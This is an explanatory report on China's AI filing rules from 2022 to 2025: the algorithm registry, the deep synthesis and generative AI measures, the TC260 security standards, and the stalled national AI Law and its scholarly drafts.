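# China's AI filing rules and the debate over them, 2022–2025

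## The 2022 algorithm registry: who had to file and what the regulator learned

China regulates artificial intelligence largely through filing (*beian*), in which a company submits specified information to a regulator and receives a filing number. The first filing system for algorithms opened in March 2022. It covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts, videos, goods or job adverts a person sees. The government later extended it to deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, and in 2023 added a separate procedure, with safety testing, for public generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs these systems. Much of the debate is about how much the CAC learns from a filing, and whether filing is only a notice or works in practice as a permit.

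### The regulator and its rules

The CAC began in 2011 as an office inside the government's information department, set up to clean up online content. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the office merged in 2014 with the staff of a Communist Party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping, and a 2018 restructuring placed it directly under the party's Central Committee. It is now a single institution with both a party name and a state name. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its authority beyond content to cybersecurity, data and privacy. Unlike most Chinese regulators, it publishes neither its organisational structure nor its budget.

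The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the 2022 Provisions) are "departmental rules", not a law passed by the legislature. Ministries and similar agencies can issue such rules, which are binding (NPC Observer, *NPC 2023*, 2023). The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council, China's cabinet, writes administrative regulations beneath them (China's State Council, 2014). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the 2022 Provisions at an office meeting on 16 November 2021, with the agreement of the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, according to the decree printed at the head of the CAC's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022).

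The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022, only about six months after the CAC released its draft on 27 August 2021. Their legal status is open to question, because departmental rules are supposed to come from State Council agencies and DigiChina doubts that the CAC still counts as one. The three co-signing bodies do belong to the State Council, so the doubt probably matters less here than for rules the CAC issues alone.

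The regulator started with recommendation algorithms partly because of their reach. Weibo, a microblogging platform, had 605 million monthly users in late 2023, according to Renmin University's report on the site's trending topics, *2023年微博热点趋势报告* (2024). *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (McGregor, 2022) pointed out that such systems also determine what people buy and which routes food couriers ride. In its own explanation, translated in Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, the CAC listed discrimination, higher prices for existing customers, designs that feed addiction and a threat to "ideological security".

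The state had been disciplining its technology firms since November 2020, when regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute. The Star's *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022), a Reuters report, placed the algorithm rules within that crackdown. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told McGregor that half of the provisions dealt with consumer rights and half with tighter control of content. That seems a fair reading, since the rules let users switch recommendations off and also order platforms to spread "positive energy".

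### Who had to file, and when

A company must file only if it uses an algorithm covered by Article 2 of the 2022 Provisions and its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it can shape public opinion or move people to act together. Article 2 covers algorithms that generate content, push personalised content, rank, search and filter, or dispatch work such as delivery orders.

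The 2022 Provisions do not define that second phrase, but the CAC's November 2018 rules on security assessments do (available in English in Creemers's *Translation*, 2018). Those rules cover forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and mini-apps, among others, plus any other service that gives public opinion a channel or could incite the public to specific activities. This last category has no obvious limit, and a shopping app with a busy comment section could plausibly fall under it.

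Articles 24 to 26 set out the procedure for a company that meets the test; the wording here follows Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022). Within 10 working days of launching the service, the company must enter in the CAC's online filing system its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The national or provincial CAC office then has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and give its reasons. The company must display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry. It has 10 working days to report any change in the filed information, and 20 working days to deregister after it closes the service.

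The filing period therefore starts at launch. On their face, these articles impose a duty to notify, because they do not require a company to wait for a filing number before opening to users, and the only ground for refusal in Article 25 is missing paperwork.

Article 27, however, separately requires the same companies to conduct a security assessment under existing state rules, and the 2018 rules require them to submit the report before a new service goes online. The company may do the assessment itself. Officials of the CAC and the police review the report on paper and can order a new assessment or visit the premises, but the rules do not explicitly require the company to wait for their answer before launching. In 2022, a company therefore had to submit the security report before launch and the registry filing just after it, but neither was an application for permission.

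Chinese lawyers have not settled what kind of legal act filing is. In the university journal article *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, Liu (2025) wrote that disputes over filing's legal nature were still hindering the system's implementation. Liu wanted the law to treat filing as a purely factual act by the administration.

The penalties are small. A company that fails to file faces a warning and an order to correct the matter. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), had proposed fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. Even the higher maximum is under US$16,000. *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1* (Huld, 2021) called that amount insignificant for a large technology company. In 2022 the same regulator fined the ride-hailing company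 DiDi US$1.2 billion under separate laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Large companies were probably more concerned about those wider powers than the 100,000 yuan fine when they filed.

The CAC also ran a campaign on algorithms from April to December 2022. The notice launching it appears in Webster's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022). The CAC told local offices to press companies to file promptly and sent joint teams to inspect some companies on site.

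### The first 30 entries

On 12 August 2022 the CAC published its first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）*. It covers 30 algorithms and gives each one's name, type, owner, product, main use and filing number. Seventeen push personalised content, four search or filter, four rank, three dispatch deliveries or predict their arrival, and two generate or convert content. The list includes algorithms from Alibaba's Taobao, Tencent's WeChat, Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok) and the delivery company Meituan.

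The list did little to clarify who had to file. The law firm Linklaters, in *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, counted 24 companies and noted that some entries had little to do with public opinion in the ordinary sense, such as job recommendations, food delivery and a tool that turns voice messages into text. Linklaters suggested that companies were eager to look compliant or that provincial CAC offices were reading the test broadly. Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have*, a post on a technology blog, named companies that were missing but looked just as eligible, including DiDi, the retailers JD and Pinduoduo, the video site Bilibili and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Their absence proves little, because a first batch is bound to be incomplete, but the inclusion of a voice-to-text tool is harder to explain from the wording of the test.

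Behind each row stands a public filing, usually a single page with six short answers. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, took Weibo's "hot search" list as their example. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, report that the filing describes the ranking roughly like this:

hot search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

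The description may well be accurate, but it does not explain how Weibo measures any of the popularity terms, over what period, or what sets the coefficient. Sheehan and Du observe that someone who had never seen the algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

Article 11 of the 2022 Provisions requires platforms to set up manual intervention and to present content in line with "mainstream value orientations", particularly on hot search lists. The formula also has no term for this. Tencent's entry on the CAC's list is more explicit, describing its news headlines algorithm as ordering selected stories through "intervention strategies".

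Some companies published more. In a disclosure translated by Pekingnology, Douyin said that a deep learning model uses past clicks, viewing time, likes and shares to estimate how likely a user is to interact with an item. It also said that the app mixes in some random content so that users do not see only what they already like. Users can learn from this roughly how the app chooses what to show them, but no one could use it to check or copy the system.

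### What the CAC sees

The regulator sees more than the public does. The best evidence for this is the filing system's user manual, which anyone could download. The form has three sections, covering the company, the algorithm and the product. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that in practice the company section has to be approved first.

Much of the filing is routine. Pekingnology's field-by-field review of the manual found that a company must provide its registration number and monthly active users, say whether the product requires real-name registration, and describe the algorithm in at most 200 characters. It must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or identity data, and upload its security self-assessment as a file of up to 20 megabytes. Han Kun identifies this self-assessment and a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security as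 the substantive documents, because they cover who is in charge, what internal rules exist, and what safeguards are in place. None of this information is made public. The manual gives only the headings for two more sections, on the algorithm's "strategy" and on its risks and their prevention.

Two readings of the filing manual differ on whether companies had to disclose their training data. Sheehan and Du read it as requiring companies to name every open-source and self-built data set behind the model, with its source. Pekingnology says this field is optional. The difference matters because the list of data sets is almost the only item on the form that bears directly on how a model came to behave as it does. If the field is optional, the CAC may have learned very little about training data from companies that preferred not to disclose it.

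Sheehan and Du also caution that outsiders cannot see the uploaded self-assessments, which could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. Outsiders also don't know how the CAC defines security. Sheehan and Du write that it could involve control of public expression, which would fit entries such as Baidu's algorithm for finding and disposing of illegal content, but that it could also cover other problems, such as misuse of generative models. They contrast the registry with model cards, the short documents in which some AI developers report how well a model performs for different groups of people. The Chinese registry is not set up for citizens to judge bias, and the final 2022 Provisions dropped a clause in the draft that banned discriminatory user tags.

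### Did the state get the code?

When the list came out, some observers concluded that Beijing now held the algorithms themselves. Interconnected wrote that the CAC had "gained access" to them, and that it effectively had TikTok's as well, because ByteDance shares algorithms across its apps. News reports were more cautious. Zhang (2022) wrote in *Alibaba, ByteDance share 'prized algorithms' with Beijing for first time* that it was unclear whether companies had shown their software to regulators in private, and Schaefer told McGregor that the CAC's eventual access to code was "a big question mark".

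The manual does not support the stronger claim, since its screenshots show no field for source code. Sheehan and Du add that further reporting also suggested the regulator had no direct access. A 200-character description and some data set names would not be enough to rebuild Douyin's recommendation system, let alone TikTok's.

The CAC can also get information about algorithms outside the registry. Article 28 requires companies to give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support, and the legal scholar Zhai Wei told Zhang that the CAC wanted only basic information for now but might seek more when it investigated a complaint. It is not publicly known whether inspectors have ever used that power to read code.

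Other critics argued the opposite, that the registry gave the state almost nothing. Schaefer told the BBC that the published data was "surface level", a remark repeated in Computing's *Chinese tech giants share algorithms with the Government*. Sheehan and Du agreed about the public entries. They added that even the developers of a deep learning system often cannot explain its individual decisions, so it is uncertain what any disclosure could reveal. They also questioned how well the regulator's staff understood the technology, citing a report that ByteDance employees meeting with CAC officials had to use metaphors and simple terms to make themselves understood.

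They respond to these doubts by arguing that a regulator has to start somewhere. Before the registry, officials did not know which algorithms mattered or what they were missing. The CAC can use even a sparse record to find gaps in its information, and the record provides "scaffolding" for later demands. They compare the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which outsiders dismissed as clumsy and futile until the state gradually tightened its controls and got roughly what it wanted.

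In December 2022 this was a prediction based on an analogy, which is weak evidence, but the legal text makes it plausible. Article 24 ends its list of required items with "other such information", which appears to let the CAC add fields without new legislation. The CAC could also require new kinds of company to file through the same system, and it soon did. By August 2023, Han Kun reported, rules on deep synthesis had extended the filing duty to companies that supply the underlying technology as well as those that offer the service, and the CAC had added deep synthesis to the form's existing category for algorithms that generate content.

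## How filing became a safety test for generative AI, 2023–2024

### Deep synthesis joins the registry

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) first extended algorithm filing beyond recommendation algorithms. The government adopted them on 25 November 2022, five days before the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They are best known for covering deepfakes, but Article 23 lists image generation, music generation and question-and-answer dialogue alongside face swapping and voice conversion. Chinese chatbots therefore came under these rules before the CAC had published any draft rules on generative AI.

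Article 19 extends filing to service providers that meet the public opinion test and to their "technical supporters", such as a firm that licenses a voice-cloning model to a video app. According to the translation in CYRILLA, a database of internet law, service providers follow the 2022 filing procedure, while technical supporters must "refer to" it. This wording leaves some doubt about whether technical supporters have to meet the public opinion test themselves.

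Article 13 may have mattered more in practice. It requires app stores to check a deep synthesis service's security assessment and filing, and to act against violations, for instance by refusing to list the app. The 2022 rules let a company file after launching its app, but a cautious app store would probably ask for the filing number before listing it.

The deep synthesis rules also require providers to mark generated content in a way that does not interfere with its use, and to keep logs. Providers must also add a conspicuous label if the content could confuse or mislead the public, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or a chatbot that imitates a person. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove or hide these marks. The Labelling Measures of 2025 set out the labelling duty in more detail.

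### The strict draft and the softer final text

The *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released on 11 April 2023, went much further. According to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), the CAC mainly feared that people would use the technology to spread sensitive or false information, sway public opinion and mobilise others. Sun and Zeng also list data leaks, fraud and intellectual property infringement, as well as foreign cases, widely reported in China, of defamation by chatbots and of suicides after conversations with them. The South China Morning Post noted that China shared its concerns about data protection, bias and the quality of training data with governments elsewhere.

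Companies had also disclosed little about their models. When the search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, its chief executive, Robin Li, cited trillions of items of web page data and a knowledge graph of 55 trillion facts. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, doubted that these figures would satisfy the CAC, because they did not cover political security, bias or accuracy. With data on that scale, no company could have vouched for every item used in training.

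The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), came out in July and took effect on 15 August. These are the changes that matter most:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
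| Outputs | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Banned outputs | Filter them, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Stop and remove them promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the mainland public (Art. 2) |
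| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension, with no fine (Art. 21) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Only services that meet the public opinion test, with no mention of timing (Art. 17) |

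The first two changes meant that companies had to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. Language models routinely produce false statements, so a chatbot would have violated Article 4 of the draft soon after launch if the article were read literally. Under the final text, a company complies if its measures are "effective", but the Interim Measures do not define that word, which left technical standards to do so.

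It is less clear how much the exemption for research and internal use changed. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* (2023), from the German think tank, treated it as the most crucial amendment because it freed uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation from scrutiny when they were not offered to the public. But Sun and Zeng had argued in June that the widely used English translation misread the draft, which had only ever applied to services for the public. If so, the exemption mostly confirmed what the draft already meant, though it was still useful to organisations such as a bank that wanted a chatbot for its own staff. Sun and Zeng's later comparison, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cited an expert opinion on the CAC's official WeChat account that supported both internal use and the supply of generative AI between such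 organisations.

The Interim Measures removed only a small fine and left the larger fines in other laws in place. Both versions of the measures first refer violations to the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The penalties in the table apply only where those laws and other regulations have no applicable provision.

The final rules also dropped the draft's requirement for users' real identities. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) concluded that people could now technically use the services anonymously. That is probably wrong for most chatbots, because Article 9 of the deep synthesis rules, which remained in force, required providers to verify users' identities.

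Inspectors' powers are also disputed. Sun and Zeng read Article 19 as requiring companies to hand over their actual training data and algorithms, where the draft had asked only for descriptions. In the English translation, the Interim Measures require companies to *explain* their data sources and algorithms and to give "necessary" technical and data support. This wording is close to the 2022 rule on inspections and leaves the same uncertainty about access to code.

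### Who pushed for the changes

The comment period closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng. By then Chinese scholars had held roundtables and published specific amendments. Seven of the scholars proposed limiting the security assessment to services that could actually shape public opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 sets that limit. Lawyers and industry representatives also questioned whether anyone could guarantee that data from the open internet was true.

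Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies whose feedback appears to have mattered, along with research institutes tied to the industry ministry. The Carnegie Endowment goes further in a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, reporting that Baidu "quietly lobbied" for a softer text. Baidu had an obvious motive, as it had opened Ernie Bot only to invited users a month before the draft came out. But the evidence for the lobbying is thin, because the source Carnegie cites is a newspaper article about Ernie Bot's launch, published almost four weeks before the draft. The scholars' influence is easier to trace, since their published proposals can be compared with the final wording.

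The CAC was also less able to get its way than it had been in 2022. US export controls of October 2022 had restricted Chinese firms' access to the chips used to train large models, and MERICS argued that the CAC's security-first approach now openly contradicted the country's ambitions in a contested technology. MERICS ranked the Interim Measures among the most heavily amended rules in the regulator's history. The Carnegie Endowment also points to the weak economy, with youth unemployment at 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version with it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was listed directly after the CAC, and in China the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence.

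Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, made the case for development in an analysis of the Interim Measures. The business magazine Caijing published it on 14 July 2023, a day after the CAC released the measures, under a title that the Carnegie Endowment translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes Zhang as one of the field's leading scholars and an active contributor to regulatory consultations.

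The phrase was already common in party circles, where its appeal is easy to see. Security officials can always justify another restriction by pointing to a risk, but if falling behind the United States is the largest security risk, the restriction can also be challenged on security grounds. Article 3 of the Interim Measures is more cautious and gives development and security equal emphasis. Neither the slogan nor Article 3 specifies how much testing a chatbot needs before public release, and the testing required in practice soon became stricter than the text of the Measures.

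### A licence in all but name

On its own, Article 17 adds little to the 2022 system, since it refers to the same security assessment and algorithm filing. Jia and Wang noticed that the final text no longer required companies to complete both before serving the public. Article 23 mentions administrative permits, but only where other laws or regulations require them.

Companies nevertheless waited for approval. In late August 2023, eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the public. Asian Legal Business described these as the first large models approved under the Interim Measures. By 4 September the number had reached eleven, and Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all of them had been required to file or some had filed to reduce later risk.

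A separate generative AI filing emerged alongside the algorithm registry. In *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, Qian treats filing before launch as mandatory for every public-facing model. Article 17 is narrower, since it still limits the requirement to services that meet the public opinion test. The CAC interpreted that test broadly in 2022, so it probably excludes few chatbots in practice.

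The procedure starts at the company's local CAC office. The developer must finish the model first, because regulators review a working system. If the local authorities are satisfied, they recommend the model to the national level, where the CAC and other departments examine it.

Generative AI filing includes testing, which algorithm filing never did. The Carnegie Endowment reports that specialised CAC teams have audited models' answers, with a strong focus on whether they respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions. The regulator can therefore check how a model answers a question about Tiananmen, for example, and no longer has to rely on a company's description of its algorithm. That reliance was the main weakness of the 2022 registry.

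A model that passes receives a filing number, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adds the model to a public list, which it updates through regular notices. One of these, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), cites the Interim Measures as the basis for the whole procedure. Under the notice, apps already in use must display the name and filing number of the model behind them in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

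Local governments gave companies another reason to apply. Qian found dozens of cities offering one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some companies may therefore have filed models they could have argued were exempt.

### What the model has to pass

The detailed requirements come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which has close ties to the CAC. TC260 finalised its Basic Security Requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* summarises an earlier draft, which already covered training data, the model itself, the provider's security measures and how to assess them. Companies test the model with prepared banks of questions, then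 measure how many answers are acceptable and how often the model refuses.

The Interim Measures vaguely required companies to take "effective measures", and the TC260 documents gave them a list to work through. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the documents, though still highly burdensome, generally made it clearer how to comply.

The risks on the list are mostly about content. A draft national standard followed, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*. In a short assessment accompanying the translation, CSET found that the standard deals with some cybersecurity concerns but mainly aims to stop models from producing material the Communist Party objects to, such as pornography, hate speech, breaches of copyright and criticism of one-party rule. Several of these would worry a regulator in any country, but criticism of one-party rule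 would not, and the CAC's own audits concentrate on it.

"Safety" therefore has a narrower meaning in this system than in much of the international debate, where it often includes the danger of people losing control of a capable model. A chatbot can pass by handling questions about party history correctly, and passing is weak evidence of whether it would help someone write malicious software.

The requirements began as a technical document without the force of law. On 23 May 2024, TC260 released a draft national standard based on them, open for comment until 22 July, according to China Briefing's *China Releases New Draft Regulations on Generative AI*. Geopolitechs reported that the draft kept most of the earlier content and tidied the terminology, with the largest change in the section on model security. TC260 justified the move by saying that regulators and companies already agreed on the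 document and that the industry used it widely. It approved the national standard in April 2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). By then companies had been working with the earlier document for over a year.

### Two companies, two procedures

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. It assesses the model against the TC260 requirements and applies through its local CAC office. The national review and the tests follow. Once it has its filing number, it can launch. It also has to file the algorithm, because Article 17 still requires that and the registry for deep synthesis algorithms still runs separately.

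Now suppose a travel agency in Chengdu adds an assistant to its booking app without training a model of its own. The app sends each customer's question to the Hangzhou model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and displays the answer. Because the model already has a filing number, the agency needs only local registration (*dengji*), which its local CAC office handles without a national review. The app must then show which model it uses and the model's filing number.

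The agency is still legally a provider under the lighter procedure. Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer generative AI services, including through an API, so both companies qualify. Article 9 holds providers responsible as producers of the content but does not divide that responsibility between them. If the assistant gives a customer a banned answer, the two companies would have to use their contract to settle who bears the cost.

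Which procedure applies depends on what a company does to the model. Qian counts it as development if the company trains a model from scratch or fine-tunes an open-source one (trains it further on its own data). Calling a Chinese model through an API, or running an unmodified open-source model on the company's own machines, counts as deployment. If the travel agency fine-tuned an open-source model on its booking records, it would move into the heavier procedure.

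Real cases can be harder to classify. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes an in-car assistant from Mercedes-Benz. Beijing recommended the assistant for filing, and several national authorities then reviewed it, even though it runs on Skylark, a model from Douyin. Mercedes may have modified the model enough to count as its developer. The authorities may also have wanted a closer look at one of the first foreign companies to apply.

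### What filing misses

The largest gap concerns updates. The generative AI list records model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share the single entry "DeepSeek". Algorithm filing was meant to capture changes, but Qian found that only a few developers refiled updated models, and only in 2022 and 2023. The practice has hardly changed since. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) added 133 newly filed services to its list and recorded a change to just one existing filing. A company may therefore display a filing number from 2023 on a service that now runs a very different model. The CAC can still inspect the newer version, but the public list does not show whether it has.

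The filing system deliberately leaves out internal use, which Article 2 exempts. Qian found five medical assistants from public hospitals among the registered applications. If a hospital gave a similar tool only to its doctors, the tool would not appear there, even though a wrong answer could do as much harm. The system also excludes military research, other non-public development, and services that Chinese companies run abroad. The Interim Measures rely on blocking for foreign services that reach users in China.

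Qian estimates the wait at two to five months for a model that a company has developed and two to three months for an application that uses an existing one, though this varies widely between cases. Five months is more than three times the 30 working days that the 2022 Provisions allow for an algorithm filing. DeepSeek released R1, V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025 alone. If each had needed a new review of up to five months, the company could have had its next version ready before the CAC cleared the previous one. This may be why the regulator has tolerated such a large gap in its records.

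## The AI Law in the legislative plans, and the case for replacing general filing

The filing rules are departmental rules, so a national statute could override them. The State Council listed a draft of such a statute, the AI Law, in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no official draft had appeared by November 2026. Two groups of scholars published full drafts. Both would have changed who has to file and when, and one would have required some companies to get a licence.

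### How a bill moves up the plans

Most national bills begin in a ministry. The ministry consults the other departments concerned and sends its draft to the Ministry of Justice, which tries to settle disagreements and can return a draft that is not ready. The State Council then submits the bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC). The State Council and the NPCSC both publish annual plans listing the bills they expect to handle.

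The State Council's plan has two levels. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) has a numbered list of bills for submission to the NPCSC, each with the ministry that drafts it. Below the list, a paragraph names the preparatory items, which the State Council is only "preparing to submit" and which have no ministry beside them. The NPCSC's plan has three levels: bills already under review, bills due for a first review, and preparatory items, which it will schedule as circumstances allow. A bill advances when the State Council moves it from the paragraph to the numbered list, and again when the NPCSC gives it a first review.

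A preparatory item has no deadline and can wait for years. Two drafts of a law to promote cultural industries were open for public comment in 2019, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. That law was still a preparatory item in May 2025.

### What the plans listed

| Plan | Entry on AI | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, June 2023 | Draft AI Law | Preparatory |
| NPCSC five-year plan, September 2023 | "Healthy development" of AI | General clause, no bill named |
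| State Council, May 2024 | Draft AI Law | Preparatory |
| NPCSC, May 2024 | Projects on the "healthy development" of AI | Preparatory |
| NPCSC, as revised in April 2025 | Projects on the "healthy development" of AI | Preparatory |
| State Council, May 2025 | Legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI | One sentence in the text, no bill listed |

The 2023 entry was easy to miss because the official English summary published by the State Council (2023) mentioned 17 draft laws for deliberation but not the AI Law. The law professor Zheng Zhifeng quoted the entry's Chinese wording, "preparing to submit", in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays by drafters of both scholarly texts. Geopolitechs confirmed that the law had the same preparatory status in 2024.

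Many reports nevertheless said that the government would submit the draft that year. The law firm Akin told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* on 16 April 2024 that the State Council's 2024 plan included the submission, but the government did not publish that plan until May. The layout of the plans probably contributed to such mistakes. In the 2025 plan, at least, the paragraph listing preparatory items comes under the same heading as the bills for submission. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also places the 2023 and 2024 entries under that heading without mentioning that they were preparatory.

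The NPCSC's five-year plan, which runs to 2028, is harder to interpret. Category I lists 79 bills that are nearly ready, Category II lists 51 that need more work, and Category III covers topics for further research. AI has no numbered entry, but a paragraph at the end of Category I includes it among the areas where the NPCSC will schedule any necessary laws "at the appropriate time", in NPC Observer's translation. The other areas include national defence, regional development and foreign-related law.

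In its 2023 analysis, NPC Observer concluded that this wording gave AI legislation the same priority as any other Category I project but did not guarantee that the legislature would consider an AI law. The previous two legislatures had reviewed about 75 per cent of their Category I projects and 25 per cent of those in Category II. AI had also moved up from Category III in the previous five-year plan. But *Updates on NPC Delegates’ 2024 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2025), a newsletter from the same website, called the entry a "research project", the label it also used for Category III topics. The text of the plan supports the earlier analysis, but the clause is general, also covers national defence, and gives little indication of when an AI bill might arrive.

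### Was the law downgraded in 2025?

The State Council's 2025 plan lists 16 bills for submission and 25 preparatory ones. The AI Law is in neither group, but a paragraph on science, education and culture in the body of the plan ends with the sentence "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". Legislation on outbound investment gets a similar sentence elsewhere. Both topics therefore rank above the unnamed projects that the plan leaves to ministries for further study. The government also marked the published text as abridged, so the AI Law's absence from the two groups is slightly weaker evidence that the government had dropped it.

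The consultancy Trivium China gave a milder reading in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), published a day after the plan's release, writing that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That fits well with the plans of the NPCSC, which put AI in its preparatory group in both 2024 and 2025, with much the same wording, and never scheduled a first review.

Trivium's description slightly understates the downgrading in the State Council's plan. The plan no longer names the bill or lists it among the preparatory items, although this is a drop of only one step from a low starting point. The new wording may matter more than the lower rank, because "legislative work" could equally mean one comprehensive statute, several small laws or an amendment to an existing one. The State Council is therefore no longer committed to an AI Law.

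Drafting had begun by then. Delegates to the National People's Congress proposed a bill in 2024, and the legislature's science committee disclosed in its report on the bill that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work and had a "framework draft", according to Changhao. The committee promised to urge the drafters to hurry. The choice of ministry was a change, because the CAC had written or led all the earlier rules on algorithms and generative AI.

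### Why it stalled

The best evidence on the reasons is a speech of 11 July 2024 by Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission. Geopolitechs published notes on the speech and judged that Wang was in effect speaking for the commission. Wang acknowledged the risks of AI but warned against exaggerating them, since too much concern for safety could hold back the technology and make China lose its competitive position. He also repeated the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. He cited as an example Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, an early law on road vehicles that people often blame for holding back the British car industry.

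Wang then argued that officials and courts should first apply existing law flexibly, for instance to decide when companies may train models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses, as they had for self-driving cars. For urgent problems, the legislature could pass small, quick laws or amend old ones. A general AI law should cover only issues common to the whole field. Following this order would leave little reason to hurry a general law.

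Geopolitechs itself predicted that the law was at least two to three years away. That has held up so far, since there was still no official draft more than two years later.

Other explanations are inferences. One is that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 persuaded leaders to leave the industry alone. The timing fits the State Council's plan of May 2025, but Wang had argued six months before DeepSeek's breakthrough for going slowly, and the NPCSC's wording hardly changed after it. DeepSeek may have strengthened an existing preference. Rivalry between agencies is also plausible, because a new AI regulator could take over work from the CAC, but there is no mention of such a dispute in the plans or the published notes on Wang's speech.

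Disagreement about the content of the law is better documented. The journal's introduction to the essays by Yang, Zhang and colleagues described the law's aims, structure and specific rules as all still in serious dispute. Zheng added that scholars in the field had yet to agree on basic concepts and that the law would have to cover both public and private law. The drafts show that the scholars also disagreed widely about filing.

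### Licences for a listed few

A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released the first version of its Model Law on 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect. DigiChina published an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft would have set up a national AI office to draw up a "negative list" of products and services that companies could not develop or offer without permission. Article 23 requires "permit management for products and services on the Negative List" and "filing management" for everything else.

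Under Articles 24 to 27, the permit is a real licence that a company must obtain before it starts research and development, and the company's main person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. The office has 45 days to decide once it accepts a complete application, and can take 10 more. Article 29 requires a new application if technical improvements or a change of users alter the risks, which would have narrowed the current system's gap on updated models. Working without a permit could cost a company up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue.

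For providers outside the list, Articles 44 and 45 largely copy the procedure of the 2022 algorithm registry, including its deadlines, but the draft leaves out the public opinion test. A company selling factory software to other companies would therefore have to file, although the 2022 rules and the Interim Measures would normally not require it to. Version 1.0 would have made filing lighter for many chatbots and extended it to much of the AI industry.

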